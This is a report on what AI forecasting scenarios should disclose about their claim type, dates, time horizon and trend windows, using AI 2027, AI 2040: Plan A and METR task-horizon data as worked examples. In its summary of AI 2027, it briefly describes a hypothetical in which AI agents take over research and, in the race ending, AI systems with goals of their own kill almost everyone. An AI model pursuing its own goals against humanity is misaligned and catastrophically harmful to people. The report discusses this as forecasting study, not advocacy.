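# What AI forecasting scenarios should disclose about time horizon, storyline and level of detail

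## What AI forecasting scenarios are and what disclosure is for

An AI forecasting scenario is an account, with dates, of how artificial intelligence and its effects on work, security or politics could develop. Governments test policies against such accounts, and research groups use them to argue about risk. Military planners and policy analysts were writing scenarios in the 1950s, but computing researchers adopted the method late. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviews 59 computing papers that use scenarios, published between January 2015 and January 2025. Forty of them appeared from 2022 to 2024.

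Before weighing any evidence, anyone who writes a scenario has to decide how far ahead to look, which course of events to narrate, in how much detail, and what would count as an event having happened. These choices shape the conclusions. An author who stops at 2030 cannot warn about a crisis in 2034, however good the evidence for it. Disclosure here means publishing a record of these choices along with the scenario.

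The word "scenario" has no settled meaning. Barnett and colleagues found six names for the method in the 59 papers they reviewed, and "speculative design" was the most common. They also excluded 183 records at the abstract stage because the work mentioned scenarios without building any. In those records, the word often meant a set of test conditions, such as the situations a self-driving car must handle. People who evaluate AI systems use it in much the same way. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), for example, asks for more openness about "evaluation scenarios", the real-world situations from which testers build an evaluation. In this report, a scenario is a described course of future events, with or without a probability attached. Its storyline is the narrative (causes, actors, turning points), and a scenario set is the group of scenarios that one study publishes together.

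### One event in four forms

Suppose the event is full automation of coding, meaning that no human at the leading AI company writes or edits code any more. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A point forecast gives a single date, such as "full automation of coding will happen in June 2030". It doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, and it may not specify whether the date falls in the modal year (the most likely one) or the median year (the year by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened). AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects such dates for many AI events. Most are medians from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and AI Digest warns readers not to treat the months or years as definitive.

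A forecaster who gives a probability distribution for when coding will be automated might assign a 10% chance by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 80% by 2040, and some chance that it never happens. The median year is then 2030, though the forecaster could still think 2029 is the most likely single year. The distribution shows how uncertain the forecaster is about the date, but it doesn't describe how coding comes to be automated.

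A model run is the output of a calculation from stated inputs. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures what it calls a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. ("Task horizon" is the clearer name, because a forecast has a horizon too.) Let the task horizon be 16 hours in January 2027, let it double every $d$ months, and let coding count as fully automated once it reaches 2,000 hours, about one working year. The waiting time in months is

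$t = d \times \log_2(2000/16) \approx 7d$

If the doubling time $d$ is six months, the 2,000-hour threshold is reached after 42 months, in mid-2030. A doubling time of four months gives spring 2029, and eight months gives late summer 2031. These dates become forecasts only when someone believes the inputs. Drawing $d$ at random thousands of times from a plausible range produces a distribution of dates. A forecaster might then shift that distribution later because 2,000 hours seems too low a bar. Forecasters call the adjusted result an all-things-considered forecast.

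A scenario is an account of how an outcome comes about. For example, one might begin in early 2028, when a company lets its AI agents merge code without human review. That winter an unnoticed fault takes down a payment network for two days, and insurers start to demand a human signature on every change. A rival in another country, where insurers make no such demand, pulls ahead. The first company stops requiring signatures, and by June 2030 its last programmers have moved from writing code to deciding what to build.

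The scenario gives the same date as the point forecast, but it also includes insurers, so a policymaker can ask what would have happened if they had held firm. Its storyline can be wrong even if the date is right, for example if coding is fully automated in June 2030 without an outage or a rival. A reader also can't tell from the story whether the author thinks it is likely.

Published work mixes these forms, sometimes in ways that are easy to misread. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents five scenarios with two endings each and attaches yearly figures to them, including the computing power used in the largest training run. That computing power initially grows by a factor of 2.5 a year in the slowest scenario and 3.5 in the fastest, and the growth then tapers off at a different rate in each scenario. The figures are mostly based on the storylines. The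 Centre explains that it chose growth rates to mirror each narrative, with outside estimates as upper bounds, and it calls the results "quantitative descriptions". A reader who treated them as independent support for the storylines would be counting the same assumptions twice.

### Kinds of scenario, and the choices in them

Barnett and colleagues sort scenarios by the question the author sets out to answer, following a 2006 paper by Börjeson and colleagues. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", exploratory ones "what can happen?", and normative ones "how can a specific target be reached?" The coding story could be predictive if the author offers it as a best guess, or exploratory if it is one of several unranked possibilities. In a normative version, the author would start with a goal, such as automated coding in 2032 with humans still able to inspect every change to critical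 software, and work out what has to happen first.

A scenario's kind determines what would count as failure. If the coding story is a prediction and programmers are still at work after 2030, it failed. If it is exploratory, the same outcome is weak evidence against it, and a critic has to show that the story was never plausible or that nobody could use it. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is exploratory. It says its five scenarios are "not predictions" and treats estimates of likelihood as outside its scope.

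Whatever the kind of scenario, the author chooses a time horizon, a storyline and a level of detail. The time horizon, or forecast horizon, is the period from the information cut-off (the date of the latest evidence used in the study) to the last date the scenario covers. It varies a good deal between publishers. The German appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* covers 36 months, while the Government Office for Science describes the world in 2030 and adds a short, more tentative outlook to 2040.

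Level of detail is how finely a scenario divides time, places, actors and quantities. The Centre for Future Generations drafted its scenarios year by year. The Government Office for Science mostly describes an end state, which it scores from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties such as capability, adoption and labour displacement. A reader looking up 2028 will find a full entry in the Centre's scenarios but scattered remarks in the Government Office's.

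Many modellers, including those in energy and climate, would call the level of detail "resolution". For example, a model with hourly resolution calculates a value for every hour. On forecasting platforms, resolution means the settling of a question, which resolves "yes" when events satisfy a rule written beforehand. Both meanings can apply to an AI scenario, so "the resolution of the scenario is poor" could be a complaint about either. This report therefore uses "level of detail" for granularity and "resolution criteria" for the written rule that decides whether a forecast event has happened.

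### What disclosure is for

People may ask for more disclosure so they can rerun the work and get the same result, compare it with other work, or judge years later how well it matched events. Each aim requires different information.

To rerun the coding model, readers need its starting value, threshold and doubling time, and for more complex models they also need the code. They can't expect to get identical results when storylines come out of meetings. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts and discarded many candidate scenarios after internal discussion. It presents its method as a "transparent record", not as something others could replicate. Such a record is still useful because readers can follow the steps and see where judgement came in. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) proposes replacing the human workshop with AI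 panels, which leaves a protocol that others can inspect. The final scenario still depends on the workshop's specification and on choices the panels make later.

To compare scenarios, readers need each one's definition of the forecast event and its information cut-off, but not its code. If one study dates full automation of coding to 2029 and another to 2034, the forecasts may not conflict. One date may refer to the leading AI company and the other to half of all software firms, or one study's information cut-off may be a year earlier than the other's.

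Judging a scenario afterwards depends on what its author wrote down beforehand. *Musings on scenario forecasting and AI* describes a plan to write one or two scenarios, wait a few months, see what came true and adjust the method. This works only if each scenario defines what would count as coming true. Without resolution criteria, readers in 2030 could disagree about whether coding has been automated if AI systems write almost all code but somebody still fixes a line now and then. Some scenarios invite challenges before events can test them. *AI 2027*, for example, offers $100 for any error a reader finds.

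Disclosure can serve one of these aims and fail another. If a model's code is public but the outcome it forecasts is vague, readers can rerun the model but can't score the forecast. Other scenarios can be scored because they have precise resolution criteria, but they include no explanation of where their dates came from.

Disclosure is also different from quality. The coding model above is fully disclosed but not very good, because nothing supports its threshold of 2,000 hours. Scenario researchers treat quality as a separate subject. In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) use the futures literature to develop criteria for judging scenarios, and note that there is little research on how to ensure quality. In *The value of mass produced Covid 19 scenarios*, Crawford and Wright (2022) evaluate the quality of pandemic scenarios and repeat the complaint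 that the usual descriptions of procedure leave out the choices, compromises and flaws.

Readers can catch mistakes when authors disclose how they chose their scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' list of parameters defines a "narrow" US lead over China as less than one year, but its explanation for discarding one combination of parameters defines it as at least a year. That combination pairs a narrow US lead with a clear front-runner, meaning a developer at least one year ahead of all competitors. If the front-runner is American, the two contradict each other under the first definition, and the Centre was right to discard the combination. Under the second definition, they are compatible. The inconsistency is probably a slip and may have changed nothing, but readers can spot it only because the Centre published both definitions and the discarded combination.

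*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published audit of AI capability forecasts, is an even clearer case of disclosure without success. Saks preregistered a prediction that his method would give a factor of at least 2.3 for one well-known forecast. It gave 1.285, and he reports the failure in full.

### Who publishes AI scenarios

Research groups and institutes write many AI forecasting scenarios, including *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' set. Governments now write them too. The Government Office for Science published its current set in June 2026 to replace one it had developed in 2023, and wants the new set to serve as a shared baseline across British government.

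International bodies tend to publish looser documents. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* covers ten benefits, ten risks and ten policy actions and urges governments to invest in foresight, but it does not describe a dated sequence of events, so it is not a scenario in the sense used here. Expert panels supply probabilities and dates that scenario authors can use. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute released the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025.

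Little AI forecasting work appears in academic journals. The RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which is by its own account not systematic, found the forecasting literature mainly on research organisations' blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms. Some of this work is still reviewed. For example, the Government Office for Science put its scenarios through expert workshops and peer review, and the Centre for Future Generations took several rounds of outside comment. But a journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its reporting checklist is complete, and nobody has that power over a blog or a think tank's website.

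Peer-reviewed scenario work on AI exists, but mostly with other aims. Of the 59 papers in the computing review, 21 were mainly about AI. The most common aim across all 59 was to learn what users and other affected people need and value. Only ten aimed mainly to anticipate threats and risks. Barnett and colleagues followed PRISMA, a reporting guideline for systematic reviews, in their review of scenarios.

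### Whether a reporting standard exists

Five searches up to October 2026, three on the preprint server arXiv and two on the open web, found no reporting standard made for AI forecasts or AI scenarios. The searches were few and did not cover news, so they could easily have missed a standard in some institution's internal guidance. They show only that no such standard is easy to find.

The searches found several documents that resemble a disclosure standard for AI forecasting scenarios but cover other subjects. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting the results of tests that developers run on existing models, beginning with chemical and biological dangers. The World Conference on Research Integrity (2026) is drafting a global standard for disclosing the use of AI in research articles, with the second of three consultation rounds running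 from July to October 2026. That standard might one day require scenario authors who publish in journals to report drafting with a language model, but it would not cover their choice of forecast horizon.

The proposal closest in spirit comes from Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require AI developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including evaluations meant to forecast what future models can do. Extending this requirement to scenario authors would be a small step, though the proposal itself addresses only developers' cases for safety.

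Researchers have known for some time that AI scenarios lack a disclosure standard. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda built on several rounds of questions to experts, listed how best to report forecasts to different audiences as an open problem. The Centre for Future Generations cites a literature review by Neels which found that foresight for technology governance still lacks standardised frameworks. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels* calls its own level of transparency uncommon in scenario generation. An author who wants to disclose properly in 2026 therefore has to write a list of items to disclose or borrow one from a field that already has such lists, such as energy modelling or epidemic forecasting.

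## Saying what kind of claim a scenario makes

A scenario's disclosures should start with what kind of claim it makes. Readers need to know whether it is predictive, exploratory or normative, whose view it represents if its authors disagree, and which statistic its dates represent. For example, newspapers misreported *AI 2027* nine months after it was published in April 2025, even though its authors had disclosed most of this information somewhere at publication.

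The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, produced the scenario. In the story, AI agents take over AI research at a fictional American company during 2027 and keep improving until they are superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of the two endings, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 AI systems with goals of their own kill almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and things turn out better.

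### Labelling the parts

A single sentence is usually enough to label a whole scenario. *AI 2027*, for example, is predictive. It describes its scenario as a best guess and gives predictive accuracy as its goal. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project notes that some people mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of bringing an outcome about, and denies doing so.

The label doesn't fit every part equally well, though. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team considered the race ending the more likely of the two. They wrote the slowdown ending partly to see what success would look like if it happened, and partly because a single ending might have made them seem more confident than they were. The slowdown ending is therefore closer to a conditional forecast than to a best guess.

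Lifland said the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the biggest questions, such as when the AI takeoff happens and how far the government gets involved, but had to fill in many specifics that it considered improbable. For example, the story gives one account of what the AI systems end up wanting, and Lifland recalled giving that account a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. A critic who objects that the account is unlikely therefore agrees with the team. The team could have prevented this misunderstanding by marking which statements were forecasts and which were there to make the story concrete.

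Exploratory scenarios need a label too, because readers tend to rank them by likelihood even when the author doesn't. Climate researchers have long disputed whether such scenarios should carry probabilities, but an author who hasn't estimated any should say so.

### How the mode and the median come apart

A single date in a scenario usually represents a probability distribution over possible dates. For AI milestones, these distributions tend to be lopsided, because the event can't happen in the past but could take decades or never come. The table shows what an invented forecaster might believe at the start of 2026 about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do.

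| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
| 2028 | 12% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 9% | 51% |
| 2031 | 7% | 58% |
| 2032 | 6% | 64% |
| 2033 | 5% | 69% |
| 2034–2040 | 16% | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | – |

The modal year is 2027, and the median year is 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. So the forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while believing there's an 80% chance AGI will arrive later or never.

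The mode also depends on the length of the periods being compared. In two-year blocks, 2026–2027 has a 20% probability and 2028–2029 has 22%, so the most likely block doesn't contain the most likely year. The median stays in 2030 however one groups the years. An author who reports a mode should therefore give the length of the period and its probability.

A percentile can also confuse readers because it can refer to either date or speed. The end of 2027 is the 20th percentile of this forecaster's arrival dates, but a story in which AGI arrives then is faster than 80% of the possibilities, so someone might also call it an 80th percentile scenario. It is safer to write "we think there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027".

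Now suppose two years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. Only 80 of the original 100 percentage points remain, and once they are rescaled, the mode is 2028 and the median is 2032. Anyone who compares the old mode with the new median will report a five-year delay, although the mode has moved by only one year and the median by two.

### Where the year 2027 came from

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when the team began its first draft in January 2024. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028, mostly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had been developing for the project's timelines model. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, he wrote that the team considered shifting the story by about a year but decided against it, because the rewrite would have taken a lot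 of time and wouldn't have changed the implications. He added that they would have rewritten the story if they had concluded from the modelling that 2027 was implausible.

The story kept 2027 as its date, although that year was at first one man's median forecast and had become his mode by the time the story was published.

His co-author's view was different throughout. In January 2026 the team published a history of both men's medians for AGI, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

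| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The two medians were eleven years apart when drafting started and three years apart at publication. Readers in April 2025 couldn't easily find this out. The first footnote on the AI Futures Project's site disclosed that the authors disagreed somewhat, that "our median" for AGI was somewhat later than the story, and that the story showed "something like our mode". It gave no years or names, and members with medians of 2028 and 2031 don't share one median. Writing from memory in the LessWrong comments, Kokotajlo conceded that the footnote hadn't given his figure. The separate timelines forecast listed Lifland's and Jurkovic's medians because they had written it.

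Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the scenario's prose, gave the fullest explanation at launch in his Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, but that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested thinking of the story as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

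Alexander's description is compatible with the footnote, since 2027 can be both the mode and a fast case, as it is in the table above. But his description is much more useful, because readers can work out from it that the chance of events moving this fast was roughly one in five. They still can't tell whose estimate that is.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits four people with the scenario's content and Alexander with rewriting it, but doesn't attribute the timeline to any of them. Lifland has since explained that the scenario was meant to express Kokotajlo's view, not a blend, and that he prefers giving one person the final say to designing by committee. That seems to me a reasonable way to write a coherent story, but only if readers know whose view it expresses.

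The story also mixes statistics. Its starting date is a mode, but its authors called the speed of progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess" and thought it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. In that year, AI goes from mostly being able to do a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything. At a fifth of the speed, a transition that starts in January 2027, as in the story, would last until the end of 2031. Because the end date combines a modal start with a median duration, readers can't tell from the story which percentile that date represents.

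### What the newspapers compared

At the end of December 2025 the project released a new forecasting model, and several newspapers reported that the team had postponed its predictions. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the year the team had thought most likely. It then reported a delay of about three years and gave 2034, seven years after 2027, as the new date for superintelligence. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, a syndicated Guardian story, also mentioned that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had longer timelines. TechCentral.ie compared 2027 with the early 2030s and 2034 without naming any statistic. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* called 2027 "only a central estimate", which would fairly describe a median but not this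 mode.

The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared its old mode with the new model's output at median parameters. That output is a third statistic, found by setting every input to its median and running the model once, and it is easy to confuse with a median. Suppose AGI requires two independent stages, each taking one, two or six years with equal probability. The median for each stage is two years, so the run with median parameters gives four years. But five of the nine equally likely combinations take seven years or more, and the true median is seven.

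Besides switching from a mode to a different measure, the comparison switched from one person's judgement to model output based on another person's parameters. The model's website showed results for Lifland's parameters by default, and the newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's view, although a note on the site explained whose parameters they were. The results also differed from Lifland's own judgement. His all-things-considered median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier than his model's result, because he thought the model made the later stages of progress too slow.

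Measured the same way, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved two to three years later between April 2025 and January 2026, and Lifland's moved three to four years later. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, but the jump from 2027 to 2034 greatly overstates how much either man had changed his mind, even allowing for 2034 being a date for superintelligence rather than AGI.

The team called the comparison wrong "but tricky" and accepted part of the blame, because it hadn't reported its new mode or its old medians very prominently. It changed the model site's default to Kokotajlo's parameters and published a table that separates modal years, medians and results with median parameters. It had already added a note to the foreword of *AI 2027* on 22 November 2025, explaining that 2027 had been the modal year and that the authors' medians were somewhat later.

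That note was online before the newspapers wrote about the new model, so it evidently wasn't enough. Both the Independent and the Guardian knew that 2027 was the "most likely" year, but they had no equally visible new modal year to compare it with. An author who publishes a mode in the first edition should publish one in every update, next to the median.

### Whether choosing the mode misleads

Some readers object to the choice of year itself, not just its presentation. They argue that with medians of 2028 and 2031, the team should have set its story in 2029 or 2030, and that choosing the single most likely year was disingenuous. They also worry that if 2027 passes without superintelligence, the public may dismiss the warning along with the date.

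Lifland replies that the mode is fine if it falls between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the author is open about it. Others add that people need to hear about a serious danger that could come early, even if it probably won't.

The percentile range in Lifland's rule excludes very little. For the invented forecaster above, it would allow a story set in any year from 2027 to 2040. The rule therefore depends mainly on its requirement to be open, which *AI 2027* only partly met. A footnote on the front page was worded correctly, but the title included the year and the page gave no median to compare it with.

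The footnote about the mode was there from the start, however, so the team didn't invent it later as an excuse. Kokotajlo also doesn't seem to have been the only contributor whose median was later than his mode. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response on LessWrong, named Jurkovic as perhaps the one person associated with the project who expected events to move as fast as the story. A commenter, apparently Jurkovic himself, replied that his median for AGI was in the second half of 2028, but that the scenario's progression of capabilities was close to his modal timeline.

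A harder problem is that the most likely storyline may not reach its outcome in the most likely year. In the AXRP interview, Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for every month will never include one, yet the chance of at least one over three years is about two in three. The resulting story is too smooth, and probably too fast if wars, regulation and supply failures can slow AI down more than lucky breakthroughs can speed it up. Lifland thought the team probably should have included more such events, but he also saw that each one would give critics something improbable to attack.

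Moving the story to the median year wouldn't remove this difficulty, because the authors would have to invent particular delays to fill the extra years, and they might consider each one unlikely. Setting a story in the modal year is therefore defensible, provided that the authors give the median and the chance of events happening that soon wherever they mention the year.

### A recommendation with a forecast inside it

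The same organisation, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026 and this time labelled the scenario prominently. The team introduced it in the announcement as "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario shows what the team thinks should happen, and they consider it plausible enough to aim for. In the story, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence until 2040.

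Other writers repeated the distinction. Alexander called the plan a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and Axios' *First look* (2026) described it as a prescription and a proposal. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, presented the plan as a proposal and gave his median forecast separately. The word "plan" in the title probably helped. A target is also easier to report correctly than a forecast, because it doesn't change when its author changes his mind about the evidence.

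But a normative scenario usually contains a prediction, since its authors have to say what they want to avoid. According to the announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the story without decisive government action. It is unclear from the announcement whether 2030 is a mode, a median or a convenient year for the plot. It is also unclear from the "recommendation" label whose view the scenario represents, since the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists six authors, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

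Authors should also disclose their claims about feasibility. One reader commented under the announcement that the story seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's way of thinking by 2028, and that it leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. Saying that the scenario isn't a prediction doesn't answer this objection. If the plan depends on an unlikely change in politics, readers deciding whether to support it need to know how unlikely the authors think that change is.

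### Model wording

For a predictive scenario, an author could adapt the following statement, which uses the invented forecaster's figures and adds a co-author:

> This scenario is a prediction. Its main ending is the one we expect; the alternative ending shows what we think would follow if governments intervened. The dates are the first author's. AGI arrives in 2027 because she considers that the most likely single year (14%). Her median year is 2030, and she sees a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. The second author's median year is 2034. These are our final judgements, not model outputs. Whenever we update them, we will give each author's modal and median year.

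When a summary or press release first mentions the year, it should include a shorter version, such as "2027 (most likely single year; median 2030)".

An exploratory set needs different wording:

> We all consider each of these four scenarios possible, but we have not estimated how likely any of them is. Their order has no meaning. The dates show the sequence of events and are not forecasts.

For a normative scenario, the statement should separate the recommendation from the forecasts behind it:

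> This scenario describes what we recommend. We all support the main proposal, but one of us would prefer a shorter delay. We think there is about a 10% chance that governments will adopt the proposal. If they do not, our median forecasts for the arrival of superintelligence range from 2031 to 2035.

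## Reporting the time horizon

Even with a well-labelled date, such as "2027 (most likely single year; median 2030)", readers don't know when the forecaster stopped collecting evidence, how far ahead she looked or how much of the past she drew on. An author can state all of this in a few lines. The table lists the items to report, with entries for an invented scenario.

| Item | Why readers need it | Example |
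|---|---|---|
| Information cut-off | To know which events the authors could have taken into account | 30 September 2026 |
| Publication date | To see how old the evidence was when the scenario appeared | 10 December 2026 |
| First year covered | To separate forecast from history | 2026 (everything before October is history) |
| Last year covered | To know where the authors stopped looking | 2032 |
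| Reason for the last year | To tell a limit of the evidence from a limit of the budget | The ministry that paid for the work plans six years ahead |
| Look-back window of each trend | To see which stretch of the past the authors projected forward | Task horizon: models released from January 2023 to September 2026 |
| Cap on any probability or median | To know which cases the number leaves out | The median year for AGI assumes arrival before 2100 |
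| Review date | To know when to look for a newer version | 10 June 2027 |

### The cut-off and the first year

Publication can come long after the evidence was gathered. Work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began fifteen months before publication, and its lead author's median forecast moved by a year in that time. METR's report on AI research at Anthropic came out much faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November 2026.

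Even so, a small difference in cut-off changed the result. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's technical document for its model Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR explained that its number was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The gap is small beside the 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes from the report. But a reader who saw the two figures without their cut-offs could easily mistake the difference for a dispute about method.

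A cut-off date alone may also be too little to show what evidence a scenario rests on. In October 2026 METR had evidence that no outside forecaster could have had, so two scenarios with the same cut-off could rest on very different knowledge. Authors who used unpublished results should say so next to the date. If they froze a model's inputs in March but kept editing the story until September, they should give both months.

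A scenario should note if part of the first year it covers had passed before publication. A scenario that starts in January 2026 and is published that December partly describes events that had already happened. Anyone who scores it later should exclude those events so that the authors don't get credit for predicting them.

### Choosing the last year

The invented forecaster from earlier gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 51% chance by the end of 2030. If she publishes a single scenario that ends in 2028 and includes AGI, readers see only the fastest third of her forecast. If the scenario ends in 2028 without AGI, readers may conclude that she doesn't expect it, although she thinks it slightly more likely than not by the end of 2030. She can prevent both misreadings by stating the probability that AGI arrives after the scenario ends.

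An early end year can also bias a policy comparison. Suppose a government needs two years to set up a licensing system for large training runs. In a scenario that covers 2027 to 2029, the expense and delay take up most of the story, and the system operates for only one year. In a scenario that runs to 2035, the same expense and delay may look like a small burden. There can be good reasons to stop in 2029, but an author who stopped there because the funder's budget period ends that year should say so. Otherwise readers will probably assume there wasn't enough evidence to go further.

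A scenario with a later end year needs stronger evidence, because small uncertainties compound. For example, METR (2026) estimated in January 2026 that its task horizon, which measures AI ability by the length of tasks, had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with an interval from 107 to 161 days. After one year of growth at the fastest rate in that interval, the task horizon would be 2.2 times as long as at the slowest rate. After five years, it would be more than 50 times as long.

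Infobae reports that METR's researchers saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months. Even after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, however, they had no confidence in that conclusion, because their understanding of the obstacles had changed several times during the work. A scenario that runs to 2050 needs an argument that the trend will continue or an account of what will replace it. It also needs evidence about power supply, elections and wars, which no benchmark provides. One option is to split the period, as the UK government did when it added a more tentative outlook to 2040, and to tell readers in which year the standard of evidence drops.

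### How far back to look

Readers are least likely to notice what period a trend covers. A doubling time comes from a line fitted to the scores of successive models, so it depends on which models the fit includes.

Suppose an author wants to know when the task horizon at a 50% success rate will reach one working month, or 167 hours. In its January 2026 table, METR put Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The number of doublings still needed is

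$\log_2\left(\frac{167 \times 60}{320}\right) = \log_2(31.3) \approx 4.97$

METR published doubling times for three look-back windows. Multiplying each by 4.97 and counting forward from late November 2025 gives these dates:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Waiting time | Task horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 976 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 650 days | September 2027 |
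| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 440 days | February 2027 |

The earliest and latest dates are seventeen months apart, although both use the same source, starting value and target. The table shows only how the choice of window affects the date, and none of the three dates is a forecast. An author would still need a reason to expect any of these trends to hold so far outside the data, since no task in METR's suite at the time took a human longer than 30 hours.

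There are arguments for each window. A short one makes sense if companies changed how they build AI around 2024, since older models would then be evidence about a process that no longer exists. Many people believe they did, because developers began to rely much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. But the same belief can support a slower forecast. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will drop again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can't grow so quickly. The post also notes that METR's first hint of a faster trend rested on six data points.

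Short windows are noisy too. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart shows a trend over several years but can't distinguish between models released close together. Even the intervals for GPT-4, from March 2023, and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, overlap substantially. METR gave no interval for its 88.6-day figure.

Equal multiples of task length may also not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the scores of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human completion time. He found that difficulty barely increases between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, at about six minutes, which is within that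 range. Some of the rapid growth since 2024 may therefore come from models passing through this easier range, and there is no such range between 5 and 167 hours. This is a reason to distrust the February 2027 date in particular.

The long window also has a weakness, because METR didn't retest its oldest models on the new tasks. The 196.5-day figure comes from a line that combines old scores for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new scores for all later models.

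### Other things that move a trend

A doubling time depends on the task suite as well as the window. In January METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. For the period since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, although the two fits used somewhat different sets of models. The revision lowered the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. An author who cites a doubling time should therefore name the version of the suite.

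The starting value matters less here. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. On the fastest trend, that range means the horizon would reach one working month between October 2026 and April 2027. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' task horizons by up to 20%. A starting value 20% lower would delay that date by about a month on the fastest trend and two months on the slowest.

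The correction and new models also changed the fitted trend. For models since 2023, METR's January figure was 131 days. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, recorded 122.6 days on 20 February, after METR had added more models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 129 days after the March correction, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158. Poleg, in *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, gives the same 129 days and about 188 for the full series. These shifts are modest, but to reproduce a calculation, a reader needs to know the day the author copied the number.

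The calculation becomes unreliable when the window is very short. Akimov also estimated a doubling time of 45.5 days using only the last six months of data. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, that rate would have brought the time horizon to one working month in July 2026, but METR's suite contained no tasks long enough to test that forecast.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested another possible weakness, the uncertainty about how long humans need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of window matters more for the trend, since the doubling time from METR's longest window is 2.2 times the one from its shortest. An author with space for only one sensitivity test of the trend should therefore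 probably vary the window.

METR has since changed its measurements again. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take humans far longer, along with more open-ended ones. New extrapolations should start from that update, but the January table is still a useful illustration because it shows three windows side by side.

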